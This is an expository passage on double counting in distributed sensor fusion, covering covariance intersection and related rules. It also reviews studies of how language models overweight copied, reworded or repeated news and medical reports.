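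A triangular network has the same effect. In Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, another tutorial for the tracking library, sensor 1 sends its data to two fusion nodes. Fusion node 2 combines them with data from sensor 2 and passes the resulting tracks to fusion node 1, which already has sensor 1's data. Suppose both sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1, and both nodes use inverse-variance weighting. Fusion node 2 gets a variance of 0.5. Fusion node 1 combines that estimate with sensor 1's and calculates a variance of 0.33. But it has counted sensor 1's data twice, giving them two thirds of the weight, so the actual variance is 0.56, which is worse than fusion node 2's.

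The tutorial simulates three moving targets for 60 seconds, then removes the link from sensor 1 to fusion node 2 and repeats the simulation. Fusion node 1's average stated covariance is lower with the link in place, although both runs use the same measurements. The tutorial describes this as a sign of overconfidence. However, it doesn't compare the covariance with the actual errors, and its software merges tracks with a more cautious rule than inverse-variance weighting, so the result needs to be reconsidered once that rule has been explained.

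### Two nodes that keep exchanging estimates

Double counting can occur over a single link if data flow both ways. Suppose two nodes start with independent estimates of a fixed quantity, each with variance 1. In every round, they exchange estimates and combine them by inverse-variance weighting, as if the two were independent. After round one, both hold the average of the original estimates with a stated variance of 0.5, which is correct. In round two, each node receives the average it already holds. Combining the two leaves the estimate unchanged but halves the stated variance, and every later round halves it again.

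| Round | Stated variance | Actual variance | How often the stated 95% interval covers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 7% |

After round three, the interval extends 0.69 to either side of the estimate, which is 1.96 times the stated standard deviation of 0.354, but the actual standard deviation is 0.707. Comparing the two nodes' estimates would not reveal the understated standard deviation, because the estimates are identical. A new independent measurement with variance 1 would get a weight of 11% instead of 33%.

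In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated how double counting affects the tracking of a moving object. A car and a truck approach a junction, each tracking a van that is about to turn left, and they exchange and combine their tracks as if these were independent. The combined track is fairly good at first. But as the double counting accumulates, the calculated covariance becomes so small that new measurements hardly change the estimate, and when the van turns, the track continues past the turning. The severity depends on how often the vehicles exchange tracks, and if they do so rarely, even this simple rule can give roughly the right uncertainty.

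The car and the truck would have correlated errors even if they never communicated. Both trackers predict that the van will keep going straight, so when it turns, both are wrong in the same direction. Engineers call the unpredictable part of the van's motion "process noise". Suppose the two trackers start with independent errors of variance 1, and the van's next move adds the same unpredictable error of variance 1 to both. Each prediction now has variance 2, and the covariance between their errors is 1. Inverse-variance weighting, which treats the errors as independent, gives a fused variance of 1, but the actual variance is 1.5.

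After a few updates, this shared surprise mixes with the shared data, and nobody can cleanly separate them. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) argue that the literature has never properly defined "data incest" or "common information". They write that the intuition is clear for a fixed quantity with independent measurement errors but fails in more general settings. This matters because several remedies work by removing the shared information.

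### Exact remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to arrange the network as a tree, so that only one path connects any two nodes. Stone Soup's second simulation does this by cutting one side of the triangle. Fusion node 2 then no longer has sensor 1's data, so its own estimates get worse. A tree also has no spare routes, so one broken link cuts off everything behind it. A tree alone doesn't prevent double counting, because evidence can return over the same link it was sent on, as it does between the two nodes in the table.

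The channel filter solves that problem. For each link, it keeps a record of the information that the nodes at both ends already share, and it subtracts this once after combining them. If the shared estimate has variance $\Gamma$, the fused variance $P$ follows from

$$\frac1P=\frac1{P_1}+\frac1{P_2}-\frac1\Gamma$$

In round two of the exchange, $P_1$, $P_2$ and $\Gamma$ are all 0.5, so $1/P = 2+2-2 = 2$ and the variance stays at 0.5. If node 1 has made a new measurement with variance 1 in the meantime, $1/P = 3+2-2 = 3$ and the variance correctly falls to 0.33. In the relay, D could get the best possible variance, 0.333, by subtracting A's measurement in the same way.

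That works only if D can identify what to subtract. Noack, Sijs and colleagues note in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection* that keeping track of shared information can be difficult or even impossible in a decentralized network. In the triangle, a record for each link is not enough. When fusion node 2 first sends a track to fusion node 1, the record for that link is empty, yet both nodes already hold sensor 1's data. Motion also causes trouble, because once process noise has mixed with the old shared estimate, it can no longer be subtracted separately.

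In a network with loops, nodes can prevent double counting by forwarding every raw measurement with a label that identifies it. The receiver can then discard duplicates and process the rest exactly. This increases traffic, especially for nodes near the centre, which have to pass on all the other nodes' data. Nodes along a path can save bandwidth by adding up the contributions of their measurements and forwarding only the sum. But a receiver can't separate the measurements in a sum, so double counting can recur in any network where two sums may contain the same measurement.

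The most thorough remedy is to keep a record of the covariance $c$ between every pair of errors. Bar-Shalom and Campo worked out the best combination of two estimates in that case in 1986. For a single quantity its variance is

$$P=\frac{P_1P_2-c^2}{P_1+P_2-2c}$$

In the relay, $c$ is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.375, which is the actual variance, so the result is no longer overconfident. A's measurement still has too much weight, because D has only two blends and can't recover the original measurements from them. With 100 nodes there are 4,950 pairs, each with its own matrix if the nodes estimate several quantities, and the matrices change with every measurement and every exchange. *Estimating and exploiting the degree of independent information in distributed data fusion* describes the correlations in even a simple network as complicated and counterintuitive, and says globally optimal solutions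 exist only in highly restricted circumstances.

### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann took a different approach in 1997. Their rule, covariance intersection, makes no attempt to find the correlation and instead produces an estimate that is consistent whatever the correlation is. For two estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ with covariances $P_1$ and $P_2$ it is

$$P^{-1}=\omega P_1^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1},\qquad \hat x=P\left(\omega P_1^{-1}\hat x_1+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\hat x_2\right)$$

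where $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. Without $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, this would be ordinary inverse-variance weighting. With them, the rule inflates the covariances to $P_1/\omega$ and $P_2/(1-\omega)$ and then combines the estimates as if they were independent.

The proof that this is enough takes only a few lines for a single quantity. Let the errors be $e_1$ and $e_2$, with covariance $c$, and let the fused estimate give them weights $k$ and $l$, which add up to 1. Its actual variance is $k^2P_1+l^2P_2+2klc$, and only the last term is unknown. A square is never negative, so

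$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\omega}{\omega}}\;k e_1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\omega}{1-\omega}}\;l e_2\right)^2\ge 0$$

Multiplying this out and taking the average gives an upper limit for the unknown term:

$$2klc\le\frac{1-\omega}{\omega}k^2P_1+\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}l^2P_2$$

Adding the two known terms to both sides shows that the actual variance is at most

$$\frac{k^2P_1}{\omega}+\frac{l^2P_2}{1-\omega}$$

This limit is the variance that a weighted average of two independent estimates would have if their variances were $P_1/\omega$ and $P_2/(1-\omega)$. It doesn't depend on the covariance $c$, so it holds for any correlation. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its inflated variance minimizes the limit and gives the formula for covariance intersection. When the estimates cover several quantities, the same argument applies to every linear combination of them.

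Every value of $\omega$ between 0 and 1 is safe, but some give much better results. Engineers usually choose the value that minimises the trace of $P$ (the total variance) or its determinant. Forsling and colleagues give an example in which one estimate has variance 1 in both directions and the other has variance 10 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. Setting $\omega$ to one half gives a total variance of 2.48, worse than using the first estimate alone, which has a total variance of 2. The best value of $\omega$, about 0.97, gives just under 2. Searching for the best value takes computing time, so Forsling and colleagues also compare shortcuts. On 100,000 random pairs of covariances for each number of dimensions, two steps of Newton's method came much closer to the best $\omega$ than a simple ratio of the traces.

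For a single quantity, $1/P$ is a weighted average of $1/P_1$ and $1/P_2$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With variances of 1 and 4, the best $\omega$ is 1, and the rule returns the first estimate unchanged. With two variances of 1, every $\omega$ gives a fused variance of 1. That is correct if the second estimate is a copy of the first. If the two are independent, their average has a variance of 0.5, but the rule still gives 1. Ten independent sensors would also give 1 instead of 0.1, which makes a one-dimensional search area more than three times as long as necessary. A rule that is given only the variances can't safely do better, because copies and independent estimates can have the same variances.

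The Stone Soup tutorial merges tracks with Chernoff fusion, which for Gaussian estimates is the same as covariance intersection. In the simplified triangle with variances of 1, fusion node 1 would combine sensor 1's variance of 1 with fusion node 2's variance of 0.5 and get 0.5, which is correct. With the link removed, it would combine two variances of 1 and get 1, twice the correct value. So the triangle can have the lower covariance without being overconfident. The full simulation is more complicated and may double count data, but only comparing its estimates with the true positions could show this.

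Covariance intersection requires unbiased and consistent inputs. Suppose that after three rounds of careless exchange, one node reports a variance of 0.125 when the actual variance is 0.5, while another correctly reports 0.4. Minimising the variance puts all the weight on the overconfident node. Using covariance intersection only at the last step therefore can't correct double counting that happened earlier in the network. It also doesn't remove a bias that the sensors share.

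A node may also save bandwidth by sending only the variances of its position and speed, without the covariance between them. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Data Fusion* that this shortened version is generally inconsistent. Multiplying each variance by the number of estimated quantities restores consistency but makes the estimate even more conservative.

When nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates, no linear rule can guarantee a tighter covariance than covariance intersection. The same is not true for three or more estimates. Combining three estimates at once is still better than combining two and then adding the third. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, the total variance is 7.89 instead of 8.41.

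### What partial knowledge buys

Engineers usually know something about the dependence. A car knows which part of its error comes from the noise of its own latest measurement, for instance, and the noise in another car's sensor is normally independent of that. Split covariance intersection divides each covariance into an independent part $P^I$ and a part $P^D$ with unknown correlation, and inflates only the second:

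$$P^{-1}=\left(P_1^I+\frac{P_1^D}{\omega}\right)^{-1}+\left(P_2^I+\frac{P_2^D}{1-\omega}\right)^{-1}$$

If two estimates each have variance 1 and half of each variance comes from independent errors, setting $\omega$ to one half inflates both variances to 1.5 and gives a fused variance of 0.75. If 90% is independent, the fused variance is 0.55, close to the 0.5 for fully independent estimates. These results are valid only if the independent share is correct. If the second estimate is really a copy of the first, the calculation that assumes half is independent still gives 0.75, but the actual variance is 1. Noack and colleagues point out that the independent parts may be impossible to identify in a network of relays.

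A limit on the correlation gives the same kind of improvement. If the correlation between two estimates of variance 1 can't exceed $\rho$, the fused variance is at most $(1+\rho)/2$, so a guaranteed maximum correlation of 0.5 again gives 0.75. *Estimating and exploiting the degree of independent information in distributed data fusion* tries to estimate the dependence from the behaviour of the network, which amounts to covariance intersection with weights that add up to more than 1. Its preliminary results show significant advantages, but the estimated correlation may be too low, which would make the fused estimate overconfident again.

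Inverse covariance intersection is for networks where shared data are the only cause of dependence. It starts from the channel filter's formula, in which the shared information $\Gamma^{-1}$ is unknown. Neither node can share more than it has, so $\Gamma^{-1}$ can't exceed $P_1^{-1}$ or $P_2^{-1}$ in any direction. The rule subtracts an upper bound that covers every possibility:

$$P^{-1}=P_1^{-1}+P_2^{-1}-\left(\omega P_1+(1-\omega)P_2\right)^{-1}$$

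If two estimates of a single quantity each have variance 1, the variance of their combination must still be treated as 1, because one may be a complete copy of the other. With several quantities, the shape of the covariances limits how much information the nodes can share. If one sensor has variance 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the other has the reverse, they can't be copies of each other.

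| Rule | What it assumes about the dependence | Fused variance in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | None | 0.8 |
| Largest ellipsoid | Shared data, overlapping as much as possible by volume | 1.0 |
| Inverse covariance intersection | Shared data, any overlap | 1.18 |
| Covariance intersection | Anything | 1.6 |

Noack and colleagues found a case in which the largest-ellipsoid method, also known as ellipsoidal intersection, gives too small a stated covariance, even though the method looks attractive in the table. They also tested the rules on a network of ten nodes with several loops, where each node measured a position along a different direction. Over 50,000 runs, inverse-variance weighting severely understated the error at the last node, and the largest-ellipsoid method also understated it. Covariance intersection and its inverse version were both consistent,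 and the inverse version had a smaller stated covariance and a smaller actual error.

Over 1,000 runs with the simulated van, Forsling and colleagues found that the rules produced similar position errors most of the time. In the turn, however, inverse-variance weighting did worse and badly understated its error. Both intersection rules overstated their uncertainty, covariance intersection most of all. The largest-ellipsoid method came closest to the right amount but sometimes understated it. For this set-up, the researchers suggest either that method or inverse covariance intersection, depending on how much robustness the application requires. Covariance intersection guards against extreme correlations that seldom occur in practice, so its main drawback here was exaggerated uncertainty rather than a worse position estimate.

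Inverse covariance intersection also has an easily missed weakness. Noack and colleagues prove that shared data stay intact when nodes apply the rule repeatedly, as long as shared data are the only source of dependence. But according to Ajgl and Straka, this guarantee does not hold in general if the input covariances are only upper limits, if nodes reuse estimates, or if the object moves. A tracking network may well meet all three conditions. Plain covariance intersection can handle inflated covariances, which is a good reason to keep using it in networks that nobody fully controls.

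Ajgl and Straka then examined the opposite assumption, that the dependence comes entirely from a common noise of unknown size. They call the result disappointing because the best guaranteed covariance is no smaller than with covariance intersection. Knowing the kind of dependence therefore may not reduce the guaranteed covariance if the size of the dependence is unknown.

Knowing the size of the correlation between errors helps. In *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) extended the split rule to errors whose correlation the designer can calculate, such as process noise with a known covariance. The original rule has to treat that correlation as unknown. They proved that the extended rule gives the best possible guarantee for two estimates with this structure. In their example, two nodes track the same object, each measuring it along a different axis.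 Minimising the total variance with their numbers gives about 9.5 for covariance intersection, 8.2 for the split rule and 6.8 for the extended rule, compared with 11.1 for the better node alone. The improvement depends on a correct model of how the object moves. If the object turns more sharply than the model allows, the process noise is larger than the designer assumed, and the guarantee no longer applies.

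A version for probabilities takes a weighted average of the log-odds, with weights that add up to 1. For the two observers who each give a probability of 0.80 that the bridge is passable, the result is 0.80, which is correct if one has copied the other but too low if they are independent. The rule counts shared evidence only once, but Forsling and colleagues warn that it lacks the guarantee of covariance intersection, and that researchers have not yet settled what counts as a conservative estimate for probability distributions in general.

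## How language models treat repeated reports

A node in a sensor network can keep a record of what it has already shared. An aggregator model that reads ten news articles usually gets only the text, so if nine of them reprint the tenth, it has to infer that from the text. If the original has a likelihood ratio of 4, like each observer's report on the bridge, a reader who starts at even odds should move to a probability of about 0.80 and stay there after reading the nine reprints. A reader who counts all ten as independent reaches odds of about a million to one.

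A reprint can add a little evidence, though far less than a second reporter at the scene would. An editor chose to run the story and might have dropped it if it had looked false.

### Copying in ordinary news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. The study's software cuts the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It links two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of the distinct sequences in the pair occur in both, and joins linked articles into chains. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains involved only two outlets, but 165 involved 11 to 50.

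The real share is probably higher, because the sample held about 28% of the full collection. If an article had only one copy, the sample had about a 72% chance of missing it.

Of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 shared licensed material and 8 reproduced a press release. One was a republished article, and the other 27 were false matches between pages with the same login text, paywall notice or template. Ignoring this boilerplate raised the share of correct links to 97% and left the overall figure at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether a pair was really dependent.

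### One report against three copies

The same researchers tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima, so the answers could not come from training data. The prompt listed one to ten reports, each with an outlet's name and a single sentence, and the model had to answer true or false. Two of the four models were small enough to run on a local computer: Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and phi4, with 14 billion. The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any reports, no model answered "true" for more than 1% of the claims.

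| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| 3 copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| 10 copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| 3 different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 copies and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
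| 3 copies and a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| 3 different wordings and a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

With three copies of a report, the two small models switched to "true" on most of the 80 claims (52 for Llama 3.2 and 55 for phi4), and neither switched away from "true" on any. Gemini Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could change little. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but this could be due to chance.

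However, a forced choice between true and false does not show how sure the model is. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini Pro answered "true" to 11% of the claims after one report and to 59% after three copies. For phi4, the share rose from 33% to 96%. The forced choice had hidden most of the copies' effect on Gemini Pro.

Knowledge of a subject gives models some protection against repeated false reports. In the three larger models, three copies of a report raised acceptance of false claims about established facts from 6 or 7% with no report to between 16% and 31%. Three copies also raised acceptance of genuine updates to those facts by similar amounts, so the models could not tell a false rumour from a real change.

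Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlet names, and accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Both repetition and the variety of names affected acceptance in phi4. When the three identical reports came from famous outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News), acceptance fell to 55% in phi4 and 50% in Gemini Pro. The drop is sensible, because three rival newsrooms are unlikely to write the same sentence independently.

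Adding more copies of a report doesn't always make a model more likely to accept its claim. Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. A longer prompt can't explain this drop in phi4, which still accepted 93% of claims when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Part of the drop came from answers that phi4 didn't finish within the length limit, but it accepted only 61% of claims with ten copies even without those answers.

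### Repetition in other words

Rewording removes the clearest sign of copying. Gemini Pro accepted every claim when the three reports worded it differently. Reporters who work separately write different sentences, but here the researchers had phrased one claim in three ways.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested the same thing with real web pages. The GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages that support one side or the other. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models only passages that contradicted their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single document. The models changed their answer on 63% to 68% of the questions when given different documents and on 70% to 77% when given paraphrases.

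For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The labelling models rated about three quarters of all the passages as weak, so a set of different documents may mix good arguments with poor ones, while paraphrases can repeat a good one. There were also fewer than five passages per side on average, so the paraphrases may have filled more of the ten available places. The gaps of 6 to 12 percentage points are modest for 200 questions, and chance alone could explain them in two of the models, but all four gaps are in the same direction. The safest reading is that several rewordings of one document can sway a model as much as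 several different documents.

Disagreement in the prompt weakens the effect. When Naphade began with one passage for each side, the models changed their answers less often and the effect of paraphrases weakened sooner. New documents then influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than repeated ones did, but paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models.

Language models prefer institutional sources, but repeating information from a low-credibility source can reverse that preference, according to Metales and colleagues' summary of *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). A model that summarises one ministry statement and five copies of a rumour might therefore favour the rumour.

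Repeating an identical message from a single source seems to add little to its effect on a language model. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a message from a software tool that reported a wrong answer. They repeated the message up to eight times and measured the log-odds of the wrong answer against the right one. In Llama 3.1 70B, one message raised the log-odds by 19.0 and eight identical messages raised them by 17.8. Eight independent messages of the same strength would have raised them by 152. In the other models, the effect of eight messages was between 18% below and 27% above the effect of one.

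A distinct second message, such as a user's sentence after the tool's report, added to the effect of the first, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. These models discounted exact repeats almost completely and distinct messages partly, whether or not the distinct messages were independent.

Kawada and Kellis repeated a message from one tool, while the three identical copies that easily persuaded Llama 3.2 and phi4 carried the names of three outlets, so the results need not conflict. The closer comparison is with three copies from one outlet, which persuaded phi4 but didn't persuade Llama 3.2 at all. Obvious repeats are fairly harmless in most of these models, but news copies usually arrive under a new outlet's name, often with a new headline and an edited opening.

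### Noticing, being told and using

To discount a copy, a model must detect the shared origin or be told about it, and then use that information in its final judgement. Experiments with medical papers separate these abilities better than the news experiments do, because public trial registers show which papers report on the same trial. One clinical trial often yields a main paper followed by analyses of side effects, subgroups or long-term results, which can all be useful but don't count as separate trials.

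Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and four small models. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model first reads the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. In the recognition task, it then sees a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper from a separate trial, ARISE, and must pick the one that adds independent evidence. In the aggregation task, run as a new conversation, it sees the main paper with only one of the later papers, assesses the claim that erenumab reduces migraines, and marks whether the evidence includes independent corroboration.

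GPT-5.5 picked ARISE in all ten recognition calls, five with the papers in each order. Yet in the aggregation task it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five calls. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. Across nine medical topics, it treated exact repeats as duplicates or as no change in all 45 calls. But it missed the overlap when a new paper with a different title and authors reported different results from patients the model had already counted.

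Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The recognition prompt defines independent evidence and excludes a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study. The aggregation prompt, as printed, has no such rule. GPT-5.5 could apply the rule when given it but didn't supply it on its own. This is still a problem in practice because people who ask for a summary of the evidence rarely explain what counts as a separate study.

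A model that counts one trial as two gets the number of studies wrong, but its conclusion may still be well supported. A later paper on the same trial may also rightly strengthen the case by adding detail. The double count causes harm when a reader takes a statement like "two independent trials agree" as protection against a flaw in one of them.

Krishna and colleagues then added trial identifiers and an instruction to group papers by study before judging, and tested this on two new topics, early treatment of HIV and a combination therapy for lung cancer. GPT-5.5 had counted the same trial twice in four of five calls on each topic, but never did so with these additions. It still credited the separate trial every time, so the additions hadn't just made it credit less evidence overall. In the kidney case, stating how the two papers were related also removed the error, as did giving a general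 rule about shared studies.

The small models failed in different places:

- Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to notice. On the first three topics they chose the independent paper in five of ten calls, which is the score of a model that always picks the same position.
- Qwen3 4B noticed but didn't use what it was told. It chose correctly in all 30 recognition calls on those topics, but kept counting the same trial twice with grouping, with the stated relation and with the general rule.

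Many of the small models' other answers were excluded from the comparison because they broke the required format. This happened in 70 of 550 calls for Qwen, 155 of 550 for Llama, and none of the 550 for GPT-5.5.

In a similar test in the news experiment, Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A careful reader would then accept a claim after three copies about as often as after a single report. The note hardly affected Llama 3.2, which still accepted 74% of claims after three copies, compared with 6% after one report, or phi4, which accepted 82%, compared with 21%. Gemini Flash's acceptance rate fell to 79% with three copies, somewhat below its 93% for one report, and to 20% with ten copies. Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, although it had accepted 64% after one report without it.

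Gemini Pro therefore overcorrected. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. The note acted as a warning about the story, which is much more than a correction to the number of sources, so a mistaken note could make Gemini Pro reject true news. But a false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

A plain table listing each report's outlet and original source had almost the same effect on Gemini Pro as the note. The table worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, though neither model matched its yardstick. In a separate test by Shao and colleagues, where the correct probabilities were known exactly, the strongest models gave dependence the right weight when they were told about it.

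Any such label is only as trustworthy as whoever wrote it. In the arithmetic tests, Kawada and Kellis had a user present the same wrong number either with "I believe the answer is" or as something "my calculator" showed. The calculator wording raised acceptance in all nine models, by a median of 18 percentage points. A copied article that describes itself as an eyewitness account could be accepted more readily for the same reason, so provenance should come from the system that collected the reports, not from their text.

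A language model may adopt a wrong answer that it would reject if asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models wrong solutions to logic puzzles in which a solution has to satisfy a list of conditions. When asked to check these solutions, with room to write out their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them. When the same solutions were suggested to the models while they were solving the puzzles, all twelve adopted between 93% and 100% of them. Qwen3 32B adopted every wrong solution when solving, although it rejected all of them when checking.

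That extreme result depends on the task. In puzzles about inherited traits, Gemma 4 31B gave its own solution in place of 80% of the suggestions it had rejected. None of these puzzles involve copied reports, but they show why asking a model whether two reports share a source is a poor test of whether its summary will account for the shared source.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

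If a model ignores a note about copied reports, software can remove the copies before the model sees them. The filter that Metales and colleagues tested groups reports into chains and shows the model only the earliest report in each, so it works only if it identifies the chains correctly.

Comparing five-word sequences works well for finding lightly edited copies. The software detected 92% of reprints from which the researchers had removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, but none of 600 articles that three language models had paraphrased. It misses paraphrases because one changed word alters all five sequences that contain it. If an editor changes every twentieth word, a quarter of the sequences differ, and the shared fraction is $0.75/(2-0.75)$, which is exactly the 60% limit. If every fifth word changes, no sequence still matches, even though the article's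 meaning is the same.

Comparing meaning instead of words can mistake independent reports for copies, because two reporters at the same event write about the same thing. On several standard measures of meaning, independent reports were almost as similar to the original as rewrites were. Metales and colleagues therefore checked how many of the names, figures and quotations in the later report were new, since an independent reporter tends to add new ones while a rewrite mostly keeps the old ones. Their software treats the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items are new. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when they told phi4 to invent a few extra details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

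They then tested both detectors together on 15,084 real articles, inserting a true or false claim into each. The model still saw only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim. Each copied false claim appeared in one original report and at least ten copies.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
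| False, in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The figures for reprints are too favourable because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those chains. The figures for rewrites don't have this flaw, and they are better than one might expect from a detector that misses 9% of rewrites. If misses were independent, the detector would miss at least one of ten copies 61% of the time, again leaving the model with two apparent sources. This happened in only three of 20 sets of ten rewrites, because most of the misses involved the same few articles.

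The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by about 2 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The drop was larger for Llama 3.2 because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well. A filter can't help much when a model accepts a claim after a single report. In an earlier simulation of the same set-up, a filter whose detector compared only wording lowered Gemini Flash's acceptance of copied lies from 75% to 65%.

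Replacing the model with a simple count doesn't work either. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. On the real articles, a rule that required two separate chains stopped nearly all reprinted lies but let in 99% of the lies from two coordinated sources. It also blocked half of the true claims, because the researchers had given those claims a single origin.

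The filter's biggest gap is the most common kind of copying, in which a journalist rewrites an agency story or press release and usually adds a local name or figure. The test for new items recognised only 11 of 63 real pairs of this kind as copies. The filter works well against machine rewrites of one article, but it would still count most human rewrites as separate sources.

### Stronger readers

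A more capable model can lose more accuracy from bad evidence. Kawada and Kellis estimated how often each model solved each arithmetic problem unaided, then showed it an answer that was close but wrong. On problems the models almost never solved, the wrong answer raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because a nearly correct number narrows the search. On problems they usually solved, the same kind of hint lowered the share from 76% to 22%. Because a model's ability varies by problem, a source can make it more accurate on one question and less accurate on the next.

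The more accurate a model is alone, the more reliable a source must be to improve its answers. For example, suppose a model is right 76% of the time alone and 22% of the time after a wrong suggestion, and assume that a correct suggestion would raise its accuracy to 95%. With a source of reliability $r$, its accuracy is $0.95r+0.22(1-r)$, which exceeds 76% only if $r$ is above 0.74. A model that is nearly always wrong alone could benefit from a source that is right far less often. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no fixed rule based only on a source's reliability was best for any of the nine models they tested.

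Larger models may simply give documents less weight, which would make them resist repeated reports without recognising them as copies. Naphade compared ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the fitted curve implies that the largest moved about a third less in response to evidence than the smallest, though the scatter was wide. A model that gives every document less weight also learns less from good ones.

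None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The models that copies swayed most were small and far weaker than those, and the largest open models in the tests by Naphade and by Kawada and Kellis have 70 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model, and the news experiment ran it with the minimum reasoning budget.

GPT-5.5 comes closest to current systems, but the direct evidence on it covers only five pairs of medical trials. Krishna and colleagues rightly count each topic as one case, because five calls with the same prompt provide little more evidence than one, and counting them separately would itself be double counting. GPT-5.5 made the mistake on all five topics. That result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 55% even if the topics were a random sample, but the researchers chose them for their clear contrasts.

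Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 both responded strongly when told that reports shared an origin, so newer models probably will too. It is less clear whether they would notice a shared origin without being told, in ordinary articles that have no trial number to compare. It is also less clear whether they would then lower their confidence to what a single report justifies or reject the story altogether.

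## Errors that sensors and models share

A network can produce an overconfident picture even without copied data, because one outside cause can bias separate observations in the same direction. A record of where each report came from can expose double counting, but it won't reveal a shared error, and removing duplicates won't correct one, because the observations really are separate.

### Where shared errors come from

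Suppose ten receivers on one mast measure the distance to a transmitter by timing its signal against the same clock. Radio waves travel 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a clock that is 10 nanoseconds fast makes every distance 3 metres too long. If each receiver also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average of all ten has a stated standard deviation of 0.32 metres but is still about 3 metres too long.

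Maps, calibration and weather can also cause errors that several sensors share. Two drones that locate vehicles by matching their images to the same misaligned map will misplace a truck by the same distance. If a technician calibrates several sensors against one faulty reference, they will all have the same error. Fog can hide a car from both a camera and lidar.

Trackers that follow the same target share process noise even when their equipment is perfect. If the target turns unexpectedly, for example, their predictions are wrong in the same direction. In *The Effect of the Common Process Noise on the Two-Sensor Fused-Track Covariance*, Bar-Shalom and Campo (1986) calculated the effect of this shared noise for two sensors that each run a simple tracking filter. Over a wide range of noise levels, the uncertainty area of the fused track was about 70% of a single sensor's, compared with 50%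 if the dependence is ignored.

An area of 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 between the two trackers' errors, if the correlation is the same in every direction. Adding more trackers with that correlation could never reduce the area below 40%. A fusion centre can avoid the problem by collecting raw measurements instead of tracks, because it then predicts the target's motion only once.

Human experts share errors because they see the same information and have similar training. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages the magazine would sell in a year. All thirteen used the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies cited in the paper found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sports forecasting.

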